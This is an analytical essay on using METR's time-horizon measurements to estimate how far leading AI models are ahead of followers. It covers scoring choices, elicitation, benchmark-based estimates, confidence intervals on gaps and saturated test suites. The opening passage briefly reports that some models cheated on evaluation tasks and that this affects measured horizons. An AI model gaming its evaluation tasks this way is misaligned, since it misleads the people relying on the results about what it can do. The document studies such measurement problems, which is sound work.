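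METR says that the horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is shorter if METR counts these runs as failures than if it drops them or counts them as successes. It is often impossible to tell whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. METR adds that the wording of the scaffold's instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't purely a property of the model. A scoring decision can therefore change the leading model's horizon by a large amount, while the horizon of a follower that never cheated stays the same.

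METR also conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication. Early access lets METR measure models sooner, but some of what it learns that way stays private.

The TH2 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and their usefulness for AI research and development. This selection fits METR's priorities, since METR worries most about the autonomy of models that could speed up AI research. Weaker models matter less for that purpose, even if they matter for estimating a lead.

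### What the gaps do to a lead

Using an old measurement of the trailing side's models makes the lead look too long. Suppose Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of one hour in November 2025, and in May 2026 someone compared it with Opus 4.6's 12 hours to estimate the lead over Chinese AI. The gap is 3.6 doublings, or about 14 months at one doubling every four months. But Chinese developers had six more months to improve. If their horizons also doubled every four months, their best model in May would have a horizon of about 2 hours 50 minutes, and the lead would be a little over eight months. The error is six months because it equals the age of the older measurement whenever the trailing side improves as fast as the trend.

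Old figures for the leader make the lead come out too short, because the calculation uses the second-best model when METR hasn't yet measured the best. METR hasn't measured GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, which shortens the calculated lead, or any Chinese model since November 2025, which lengthens it. The American figures on TH1.1 ran up to the spring of 2026, while the Chinese ones stopped half a year earlier, so a calculation from the chart probably overstates the lead.

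METR's choice of follower models makes the lag look shorter. It picks notable releases, so it measures a Chinese developer's strongest model when it has just come out and the lag behind the leaders is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model, so a lag measured in the week of a launch is close to the shortest of that year.

The example above also mixes two task suites. Any comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with a model from 2026 has to do this. The change of suite can create a gap even for a single model: at the doubling time of 88.6 days, GPT-5's TH1 horizon is 56 days behind its TH1.1 horizon.

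The error varies between models, so no single correction removes it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and o3 have the TH1 horizons closest to Kimi K2 Thinking's probable level, and their horizons rose by 7, 18 and 29 percent on TH1.1. If Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon would have risen by a similar amount, using its TH1 figure overstates the lead by between 12 days and a month and a half, assuming horizons double every four months. For weaker models the error goes the other way: the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, so a follower at that level would look too strong on its TH1 figure. These corrections come from American models, and a Chinese model's horizon may change differently on the new tasks.

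METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so its data leave out unreleased models. It does measure some models before release, and its entry for Mythos Preview is for an early version that may not match the one Anthropic later announced. Leaving out unreleased models distorts the measured lead if developers hold their models back for different lengths of time. If the leader finishes a model three months before release and the follower only one month before, the real lead is two months longer than the lead between their public models. If both hold their models back equally long, the public record shows the correct lead with a delay.

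### Getting the best out of a follower

A horizon describes a model in a particular scaffold. Elicitation is the work of finding a set-up in which the model performs at its best. Weak elicitation of a follower shortens its measured horizon and makes the lead look longer.

METR's move from its own software to Inspect gives an idea of the size of the effect. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with Inspect. At a doubling time of 108.9 days, that difference equals 67 days of growth in the horizon. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher on the old software, which METR considers reasonable evidence that its older scaffold drew slightly better performance from them.

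Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose with the move to Inspect, which took it from two and a half months behind GPT-5's TH1 figure to ahead of it. The comparison after the move isn't fair, because METR hasn't published a figure for GPT-5 on the TH1 tasks in Inspect. Still, the ranking of two models this close can depend on the software.

Average success was higher on the old software for 51 tasks and higher on Inspect for 31, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. METR also ran three models on the new TH1.1 tasks using both systems, and the time horizons were almost the same: 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. The choice between METR's two systems therefore probably makes little difference on TH1.1.

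That test compared two general-purpose set-ups from the same evaluator, on American models, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from software made for it. Epoch AI reports that METR ran most of its early models in one common scaffold, with slight changes for two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model, and its examples include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. OpenAI also gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's examples include no Chinese developer's software, and a Chinese model may well have to be tested in a general-purpose scaffold. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions separate research on how scaffolds affect horizons.

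A common scaffold, however, helps in comparing the models themselves. If METR gives every model its best possible set-up, the horizons also reflect the quality of each company's software. Someone comparing two countries' products would want that included, but someone comparing only the models would prefer the same scaffold for both, even if it suits one of them better.

If weak elicitation leads METR to find only 80 percent of a follower's true horizon, the ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's grows by a quarter, or 0.32 doublings. At TH1's rate since 2024, that adds 35 days to the apparent lag, which hardly matters for a follower a year behind but could more than double the lag of one only a month behind. Poor inference for an open-weight model has the same effect, so METR's search for a reliable provider matters as much to the result as the choice of scaffold.

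## Estimated horizons for models METR has not tested

When METR has no figure for a model, people estimate its time horizon from its results on other tests. Estimated and measured horizons are both in hours and minutes, but they are based on different evidence.

### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

The usual method is to fit a regression line to models that have both a METR horizon and scores on other benchmarks, then use it to estimate the horizon of a model that has only the scores. Because horizons grow exponentially, people fit the line to the logarithm of the horizon.

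Single benchmarks are poor predictors. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, summarizes earlier work at Epoch AI that tried 18 of them. The median benchmark explained 62 percent of the variation in horizons, while one score combined from many benchmarks explained 85 percent. That work led to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a method that testing experts developed to compare students who sat different exams:

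$$s = \sigma\big(a\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here *s* is a model's expected score on a benchmark and *C* is the model's capability. The benchmark's difficulty, *d*, is the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting the equation finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so a model can get a *C* even if it has no scores on many of the benchmarks. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability. This is a reason to expect the logarithm of the horizon to rise roughly linearly with the index.

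In February 2026, one forecaster applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published their horizons. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI's data because some new models had few other scores, and used ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning in all. The forecaster fitted the regression to only eight models, all from 2025, and gave the most capable ones extra weight.

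The initial estimates were close to nine hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and much higher for Opus 4.6. The models shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent. Opus 4.6's higher estimate came largely from a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles for which the forecaster had no GPT-5.3-Codex result. The forecaster suspected that both companies had chosen to publish scores that favored them, so he or she moved the estimates closer together and guessed 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6.

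Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and the forecaster refitted all the estimates. ARC-AGI-2 now looked easier than before, and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, looked harder. As a result, GPT-5.3-Codex narrowly overtook Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with an estimated horizon of 11 hours.

METR's figures, as corrected in March, are 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The guess was 28 percent too low for Opus 4.6 and 42 percent too high for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both guesses lie inside METR's confidence intervals, so each is a reasonable estimate of a single horizon. But because the errors went in opposite directions, the guesses make the gap between the models much too small. They put Opus 4.6 less than a tenth of a doubling ahead, or nine days at four months per doubling, while METR's figures put it just over one doubling ahead, or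 about four months.

Donahue had more data, with a combined score for each of 19 measured models. The scores were based mostly on the developers' own published results. The main fit used the 14 more recent models. When Donahue left out each model in turn and predicted its horizon from the others, the typical error was 9 percent. The fit gave Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had not yet measured, a horizon of about 16 hours.

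That prediction depends on the shape of the curve, because Mythos Preview scored about ten points higher than any model in the data. With all 19 models, a straight line gave 15.9 hours and a quadratic curve gave 27.1. A cubic curve fit the known horizons best but gave 7.7 hours, which would make Mythos Preview weaker than Opus 4.6. A close fit to past models is therefore poor evidence that a curve will accurately predict the horizon of a new leader.

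Horizons are easier to estimate for followers, since their scores usually fall within the range of models METR has measured. METR had no horizon for Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Donahue gave it a score of 167.7, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 167.6, and predicted a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.5 has a measured horizon of 4.9 hours and came out 135 days before Muse Spark. GPT-5.2, with a horizon of 5.9 hours, came out 118 days before it. Muse Spark's calendar lag is therefore about four months.

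That estimate may be too favorable to Muse Spark. Donahue points out that its score averages strong results on images and health questions with weaker ones on agentic tasks, which matter most for METR's tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 59 percent, compared with 65 percent for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro, whose combined score is one point lower than Muse Spark's, has a measured horizon of 3.7 hours. If Muse Spark's true horizon were below GPT-5's 3.4 hours, it would lag by at least eight months, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

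### Reading a horizon off the ECI

A quicker method skips the regression and uses a rule of thumb. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) reports that, among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. If the leader's 80 percent horizon is known, the follower's is

$$H_F = H_L \times 2^{-(E_L - E_F)/5}$$

where $E_L$ and $E_F$ are the two ECI scores.

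Kimi K3, the Chinese model from July 2026, can serve as the trailing model. scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 for it from early results and put Mythos Preview at 161, a gap of 5.5 points, or 1.1 doublings. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon as about four hours on METR's chart, so Kimi K3's would be about 1 hour 50 minutes. At four months per doubling, the gap converts to 4.4 months, not counting the 100 days between the two announcements.

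Each conversion can add an error. Before Epoch AI tested Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 158.3 from an index by the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's later figure was 2.8 points lower. By the five-point rule, that difference is 0.56 doublings, or more than two months, which is half the lag just calculated. Mythos Preview's score of 161 was also converted, from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks.

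The five-point rule also holds only on Epoch AI's own scale. Donahue's scores, which come mostly from developers' reports, are more spread out. On that scale, Muse Spark and Mythos Preview are 19 points apart and their predicted horizons differ by a factor of about three, so each doubling takes roughly 11 points. Applying the five-point rule to those scores would give a factor of 14.

Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam doesn't give the success rate for this figure, but it is probably 50 percent, because the ECI-based estimates that Naam discusses for 80 percent success work out at about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's.

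*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, arrives at a similar level. The consultant read the index values off a plot Anthropic published and fitted them to METR's horizons. The fit explained more than 99 percent of the variation at 50 percent success. It gave Mythos Preview a 50 percent horizon of 40.3 hours, compared with 16.4 hours from Donahue's main fit. The two estimates are 1.3 doublings apart, so the choice between them changes the estimate of how far another model trails Mythos Preview by about five months.

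METR's suite can't settle this, since its longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. The 80 percent horizon, however, is short enough for the suite to measure. Donahue's main fit had predicted 2.7 hours for Mythos Preview, and the consultant had predicted 5.5 hours. METR's figure for an early version of the model was about four hours, so Donahue's prediction was roughly a third too low and the consultant's roughly a third too high.

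### Building horizons from other tasks

Another way to estimate horizons is to apply METR's method to different tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this with WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as training a program to recognize a shape among scattered points. The benchmark's creator could not afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on every task. The rest of the method is METR's, with a logistic curve for each model and a trend line through the leading models.

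The doubling time from 2023 to early 2026 was 4.8 months (95 percent interval 3.8 to 5.8), close to METR's, but the horizons were far longer than METR's. The table compares them with METR's figures as Donahue lists them, after the March correction.

| Model | METR horizon | WeirdML horizon | Ratio | Doublings behind Opus 4.6, METR | Doublings behind Opus 4.6, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4 h | 14.5 h | 4.3 | 1.82 | 1.38 |
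| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 h | 22.3 h | 6.0 | 1.68 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 30.6 h | 5.2 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 37.7 h | 3.1 | | |

The guessed human times are probably too long. The four language models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and when the benchmark's creator estimated times for three of the tasks, they were three to eight times shorter than the models' estimates. Adjusting for this lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months and brought the horizons close to METR's, though the creator thinks the match is probably a coincidence.

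If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the leads would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found much the same in METR's own data. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried. The doubling time could still change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

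In the table, though, the ratio between the two sets of horizons varies from 3.1 to 6.0. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 is about four months on METR's tasks, at a rate of one doubling every four months. On WeirdML the lead is six weeks at that benchmark's own doubling rate, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The two benchmarks therefore give similar rates of improvement for the leading models but different estimates of the gap between these two.

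One cause may be that task length is a worse guide to difficulty on WeirdML. When WeirdML's creator counted only the highest scores on each task, GPT-5's horizon was shorter than when counting only the lowest. A proposed explanation is that some tasks need a clever idea and little code, while others need a lot of routine code, where AI has a far greater advantage over people.

### What an estimate can confirm

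A horizon estimated from the ECI contains no information about the model beyond its ECI score. It therefore can't confirm a lead that the ECI has already shown. The five-point rule and the formula for the lag combine into

$$\text{lag} = D \times \frac{E_L - E_F}{5}$$

With a doubling time *D* of four months, each ECI point is worth 0.8 months, and the horizons cancel out of the calculation. The 5.5-point gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview is therefore 4.4 months. Dividing the gap by the rate at which the index rises gives nearly the same result. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains 14.3 ECI points a year, and at that rate 5.5 points take 4.6 months. The two figures are not independent measurements, because both convert the same ECI gap into time.

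A horizon estimated from the ECI assumes that the model falls exactly on the fitted line, so it misses any difference between the predicted horizon and the one METR would measure. Donahue's fit gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about nine hours, but METR measured 12. The difference of 0.4 doublings is evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at long tasks than its other scores suggest, and Donahue thinks that Anthropic may have trained it specifically for autonomous work.

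That assumption is largely untested for followers, because Donahue's data include no Chinese or open-weight models. If a developer trains its models towards well-known benchmarks, their ECI scores will rise more than their ability on METR's private tasks, and their estimated horizons will be too long. Anyone with access to METR's older TH1 data could check this by fitting the line without Kimi K2 Thinking, predicting that model's horizon from its ECI score and comparing the prediction with METR's measurement.

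An estimate is better evidence of a lead when its tasks are not part of the index it is meant to check. WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so part of any agreement between them about a lead comes from that overlap. WeirdML is a better check on METR's horizons, because the tasks are different, but it would be stronger if its human times came from people who had done the tasks.

Recording the prediction before METR publishes also prevents forecasters from choosing a curve because it matches the result. Donahue dated the Mythos Preview estimate 7 April 2026, a month before METR added the model to its chart. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out at 12 hours only weeks later, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

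A single correct prediction is still weak evidence. METR's interval for GPT-5.3-Codex runs from 3.2 to 14.3 hours, so almost any sensible guess would have fallen inside it. A test that covered a dozen models, including several followers, and scored the predicted ratios between their horizons would be much harder to pass by luck.

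## The margin of error on a gap between two models

A lead calculated from two horizons is subject to the errors in both. METR's tables give a 95 percent confidence interval for each model's horizon but none for the gap between two models, so anyone who wants to know whether a two-month lead is real has to calculate the gap's margin of error first.

### Where the intervals come from

METR computes an interval by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its results and refitting the curve each time. It draws families first because tasks in the same family are similar, so each adds less evidence than an unrelated task would. The suite has about 80 families of one to 20 tasks, according to METR's March note on its modeling assumptions (METR, 2026). When METR fits the curve, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much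 as four tasks that are each alone in their family.

Repeated runs of the same task add even less. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. Running each task more often would therefore do little to narrow an interval, but adding new tasks would help.

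The gentle slope of the curve also widens the intervals. If the sample of tasks happens to multiply a model's odds of success by *k* at every length, the horizon changes by

$$\frac{h_{\text{measured}}}{h_{\text{true}}} = k^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model truly succeeds on half of all five-hour tasks, but the tasks in the suite are slightly too easy and it succeeds on 55 percent of them. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1.22. With a *β* of 0.6, the value for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, the measured horizon is seven hours, or 1.4 times the true one. That error is about half a doubling, which equals about two months of lead at 131 days per doubling. This is METR's TH1.1 rate since 2023 and the rate used from here on.

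The intervals for the leading models are also lopsided. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Many tasks shorter than five hours constrain the lower end, but only a few long tasks that the model fails constrain the upper end. When a random draw of tasks leaves out most of those failures, the refitted curve hardly falls within the suite's range of task lengths and crosses 50 percent far beyond it.

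The longer tasks in TH1.1 cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. They moved the lower end much less, from a factor of 2.6 below the estimate to a factor of 1.9 below.

### The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes (117 to 480) and Opus 4.5's is 320 minutes (170 to 729). The gap is 0.58 doublings, or 76 days.

To find the error on that gap, first express each interval in doublings. GPT-5's spans log₂(480/117), or 2.04 doublings, and Opus 4.5's spans 2.10. If errors follow a bell curve on this scale, a 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 0.52 and 0.54 doublings. If the two errors are also independent, their squares add up:

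$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.54^2} \approx 0.75$$

The 95 percent range for the gap is 0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.75, or about −0.9 to +2.0 doublings. In days, the range around the 76-day lead is −115 to +267, so Opus 4.5 could be almost four months behind GPT-5 or nearly nine months ahead. Opus 4.5 is probably the better model on such tasks, with about a 78 percent chance under these assumptions.

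Assuming a symmetrical bell curve makes little difference for this pair. Treating the longer upper halves of the intervals separately from the shorter lower halves gives a range of −0.90 to +2.05 doublings. The calculation also treats the doubling time as exactly 131 days, although that estimate has its own interval.

When the gap between two models is larger, it is easier to tell which one is ahead but not much easier to tell by how much. The same method gives GPT-5 a lead of 240 days over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 65 to 415 days, so GPT-5 is clearly ahead. If two models have intervals as wide as those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, one model's time horizon has to be about 2.8 times the other's before the range excludes a tie.

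In a January note on the limits of the method, a main author of the original paper makes a similar point, writing that it makes little sense to care whether a newly released model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best (METR, 2026). A 20 percent longer horizon converts to a lead of 34 days, which is well within the margin of error.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Assuming that the errors are independent overstates the uncertainty in the gap between two models. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors are highly correlated between models, because tasks of the same human length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI for their human length, every model's horizon comes out too long. If this lengthens both GPT-5's horizon and Opus 4.5's by 30 percent, the ratio between them is still 1.5 and the lead is still 76 days.

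The published intervals can't give the margin of error on the gap between two models, because METR draws tasks at random separately for each model. A paired comparison would draw one set of tasks, fit both models' curves to it and record the ratio between their horizons. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the ratios would be the interval for the gap.

How much this narrows the interval depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together:

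$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two models' standard errors. The table applies the formula to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

| Correlation between the errors | Range of the gap in doublings | Range of the lead in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.88 to 2.04 | −115 to 267 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 to 1.62 | −59 to 211 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 to 1.24 | −10 to 162 |
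| 0.9 | 0.12 to 1.04 | 15 to 137 |

The range excludes a tie only if the correlation is above about 0.84, and METR's January note suggests that it is lower. The note puts the usual error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and the error on a comparison between models at "a bit smaller". For two equally uncertain models, the error on the gap equals the error on one model when the correlation is 0.5, so "a bit smaller" suggests a correlation slightly above 0.5.

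The margin of error on a gap depends on whether the two models do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, given the tasks' length. Kwa and colleagues report an overlap of 0.73 between models, but this is a different quantity. Part of it arises because all models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, which the fitted curve already takes into account.

METR's public data include the result of every run and the human time for every task, so anyone can calculate a paired interval. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to run paired tests across the 79 task families, but they compared ways of fitting the curve rather than models. METR ran paired tests in January 2026 to compare the same model on its old and new software.

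METR's paired test detected that o3 performed better on the old software than on the new, even though the intervals for its two horizons overlap almost entirely (49 to 171 minutes on the old software and 39 to 150 on the new). The test compared o3's two scores on each task, which removed the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more, from 122 minutes to 164, yet METR reported no significant difference in its scores. The paired test compares average success, while the horizon also depends on the lengths of the tasks the model completes. The size of a gap in horizons is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it. A paired test on GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could show whether one of them really does better on METR's tasks, but estimating the lead in months would still require the paired interval for the ratio of their horizons.

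Pairing also doesn't remove errors that affect only one model. About 15 percent of the TH1.1 tasks are public. According to METR's March note, removing them changes most models' 50 percent horizons by 5 to 10 percent but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five machine-learning tasks all count as eight hours long. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent.

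Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at tasks that ask for faster or better-performing code. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

The choice of tasks greatly affects the measured lead. GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 5.9 hours, which puts Opus 4.6 about 134 days ahead on the full suite. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays the same on the private tasks, the lead there is only 37 days. Each figure compares the two models on the same tasks, so pairing the data more carefully would not reconcile them. They differ because Opus 4.6's advantage is concentrated in one kind of task, so its lead depends on how many such tasks the suite contains.

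Estimating the lead from several models on each side would make the result depend less on one model's strengths. With four measured models on each side, the errors they don't share would roughly halve. METR tested several Chinese models on TH1, so this kind of comparison between the two countries is possible on TH1, although it would describe the gap in 2025.

### Errors in the human times

The intervals above treat every human time as exact, but these times are uncertain. METR compared tasks with several successful human attempts and estimated that 80 percent of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. METR also checked researchers' estimates for tasks that had human attempts, and 80 percent were within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 percent of TH1.1's tasks as having no usable measured time, so the benchmark uses an expert's estimate instead.

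Not all of these errors affect the lead between two models. If every task time is wrong by the same factor, both horizons shift equally and the lead doesn't change. Using an ordinary mean instead of the geometric one comes close to this case, making the times about 25 percent longer according to the January note. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it also largely cancels when two models are compared, which is why the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent.

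Leaving out failed human attempts lowers both models' horizons, and the effect only partly cancels when the two are compared. ErnestScribbler found that including those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the leader's horizon rose by 47 percent and the follower's by 28, the ratio between them would grow by 15 percent, or 0.2 doublings, so the correction would change the lead by at most 26 days.

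Random errors in the human times for individual tasks widen the intervals. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, the horizons' intervals became 14 percent wider. If the interval for the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 widened by as much, it would run from about −142 to 294 days instead of −115 to 267. The true increase is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same mislabeled tasks. If METR lists a two-hour task as four hours, for example, both models look better.

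An error in task times that grows with task length distorts a measured lead the most, because it inflates the leader's horizon but not the follower's. Random noise can produce such an error. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are in that group because their times are too high. METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are overestimates for this reason, and that the strongest models' 50 percent horizons are therefore too long.

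METR estimated the effect in two ways. The simpler one treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent and older models' by less, which shortens a recent model's lead over an old one by up to a month.

The other method, called SIMEX, adds extra noise to the human times and measures how far the horizons move. METR then extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. The horizons of models released before Opus 4.5 hardly change, but Opus 4.6's falls by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. GPT-5 is one of the earlier models, so Opus 4.6's lead over it shrinks by 85 days.

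METR doesn't put much weight on that exact figure. The method extrapolates into a region with no data, and in METR's trials the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent in the leading models' horizons, which would shorten their lead over an older model by anywhere from nothing to almost six months.

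Noise is only one source of error that depends on task length. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and the January note warns that a consistent error in them could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger people did the harder tasks. If they did, the leader's horizon would come out too short, partly offsetting the effect of noise.

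### How the March 2026 fix changed leads

Fitting the curve requires choices unrelated to the tasks or the human times, and METR got one of them wrong until 3 March 2026. Its program scored each curve by how well it matched the results, minus a penalty that grew with the square of *β*, which favored flatter curves. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a fit stable, but this one was strong enough to distort the results.

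Flattening a curve pivots it around the middle of the data. A strong model's curve crosses 50 percent near the longest tasks in the suite, so flattening it moves that point towards even longer tasks. A weak model's crossing point moves towards shorter tasks. The penalty therefore widened the measured gap between strong and weak models, which made every lead calculated from that gap too long.

METR's fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12, or 0.28 doublings, which takes 36 days off its lead over any model whose horizon stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon also fell, from about 3.6 hours to 3.4, so Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5 shrank by only about four weeks. Opus 4.5's horizon fell by a similar amount to GPT-5's, and its lead over GPT-5 went from 76 days to about 69.

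These changes are small compared with the ranges calculated earlier, but the old intervals gave no sign of them. Drawing tasks at random shows how much the result depends on the sample, but it can't reveal a mistake that METR repeats in every draw.

The corrected curve still has a related weakness. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fit, which again lengthens a strong model's horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Other models' horizons barely changed. Failing some very short tasks can therefore lengthen a leader's horizon by three hours, which alone adds 54 days to its lead.

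One remedy is to give all models the same slope, *β*. In METR's tests, this version predicted results on unseen task families better than the current method and the other alternatives, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it usually does better. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. It also makes the ratio between two models' horizons the same at every success rate, because each model's 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of its 50 percent horizon. Under the current method, the ratio depends on the success rate. Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long as GPT-5's at 50 percent, but the two are level at 80 percent.

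METR found that reasonable alternatives like these generally give estimates within its confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve. But when Nguyen and Fithian let task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans need, the estimates for some models with horizons between two and 15 minutes fell outside METR's intervals. This affects leads over GPT-4 and other old or weak models more than leads among the models of 2026.

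METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it, but nearly every change METR tried made the horizon shorter. The reductions overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. When METR combined the noise correction with four different curves, the horizon on the full suite was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. If GPT-5's horizon stays at 3.4 hours, Opus 4.6's lead over it drops from about eight months to between four and five.

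## Leading models that exceed the length of the tests

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks in the suite, and the strongest models of 2026 fail too few. At the end of January, METR released TH1.1, which has more than twice as many long tasks as TH1, but in its progress report for February it already described the new suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

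### Why the limit is 16 hours

METR puts Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on The Decoder's reporting, METR described this as the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and the longest takes 30 hours.

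Five tasks are too few because, for a given 80 percent horizon, the 50 percent horizon depends entirely on how steeply a model's success falls with task length. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon, which is well within the suite's range, as about four hours. Its 50 percent horizon is then four hours times 4^(1/*β*), where *β* is the slope of that decline. Earlier models had slopes between about 0.6 and 1.

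| Slope (*β*) | 50 percent horizon | Success on a 16-hour task | Success on a 30-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 hours | 50 percent | 35 percent |
| 0.8 | 23 hours | 57 percent | 44 percent |
| 0.6 | 40 hours | 64 percent | 54 percent |

All three curves agree at four hours. To tell a 16-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, METR would have to distinguish a 35 percent success rate from a 54 percent one on its longest tasks. With five tasks, the standard error of a success rate is about 22 percentage points, more than the 19-point difference. Running the same tasks more times would barely reduce this error.

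The shorter tasks help to fix the slope, which is why the interval for Mythos Preview has an upper end. But they help only if the curve keeps the same shape beyond the lengths that METR can test. If a model solved every task in the suite, the fit would give no finite estimate, because a longer horizon would always fit the results better than a shorter one.

Two models above the limit are therefore very hard to rank. Suppose one has a true horizon of 20 hours and the other 40, both with a *β* of 0.8. On average, the stronger model would solve about three more of the 26 tasks between eight and 16 hours, and less than one more of the five longest tasks. That is a difference of about four tasks out of 31, and chance alone typically shifts the difference by about as much if the two models' results are otherwise unrelated. A paired comparison would do somewhat better, but it would still be limited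 by how few tasks the models fail.

### The lag behind Mythos Preview

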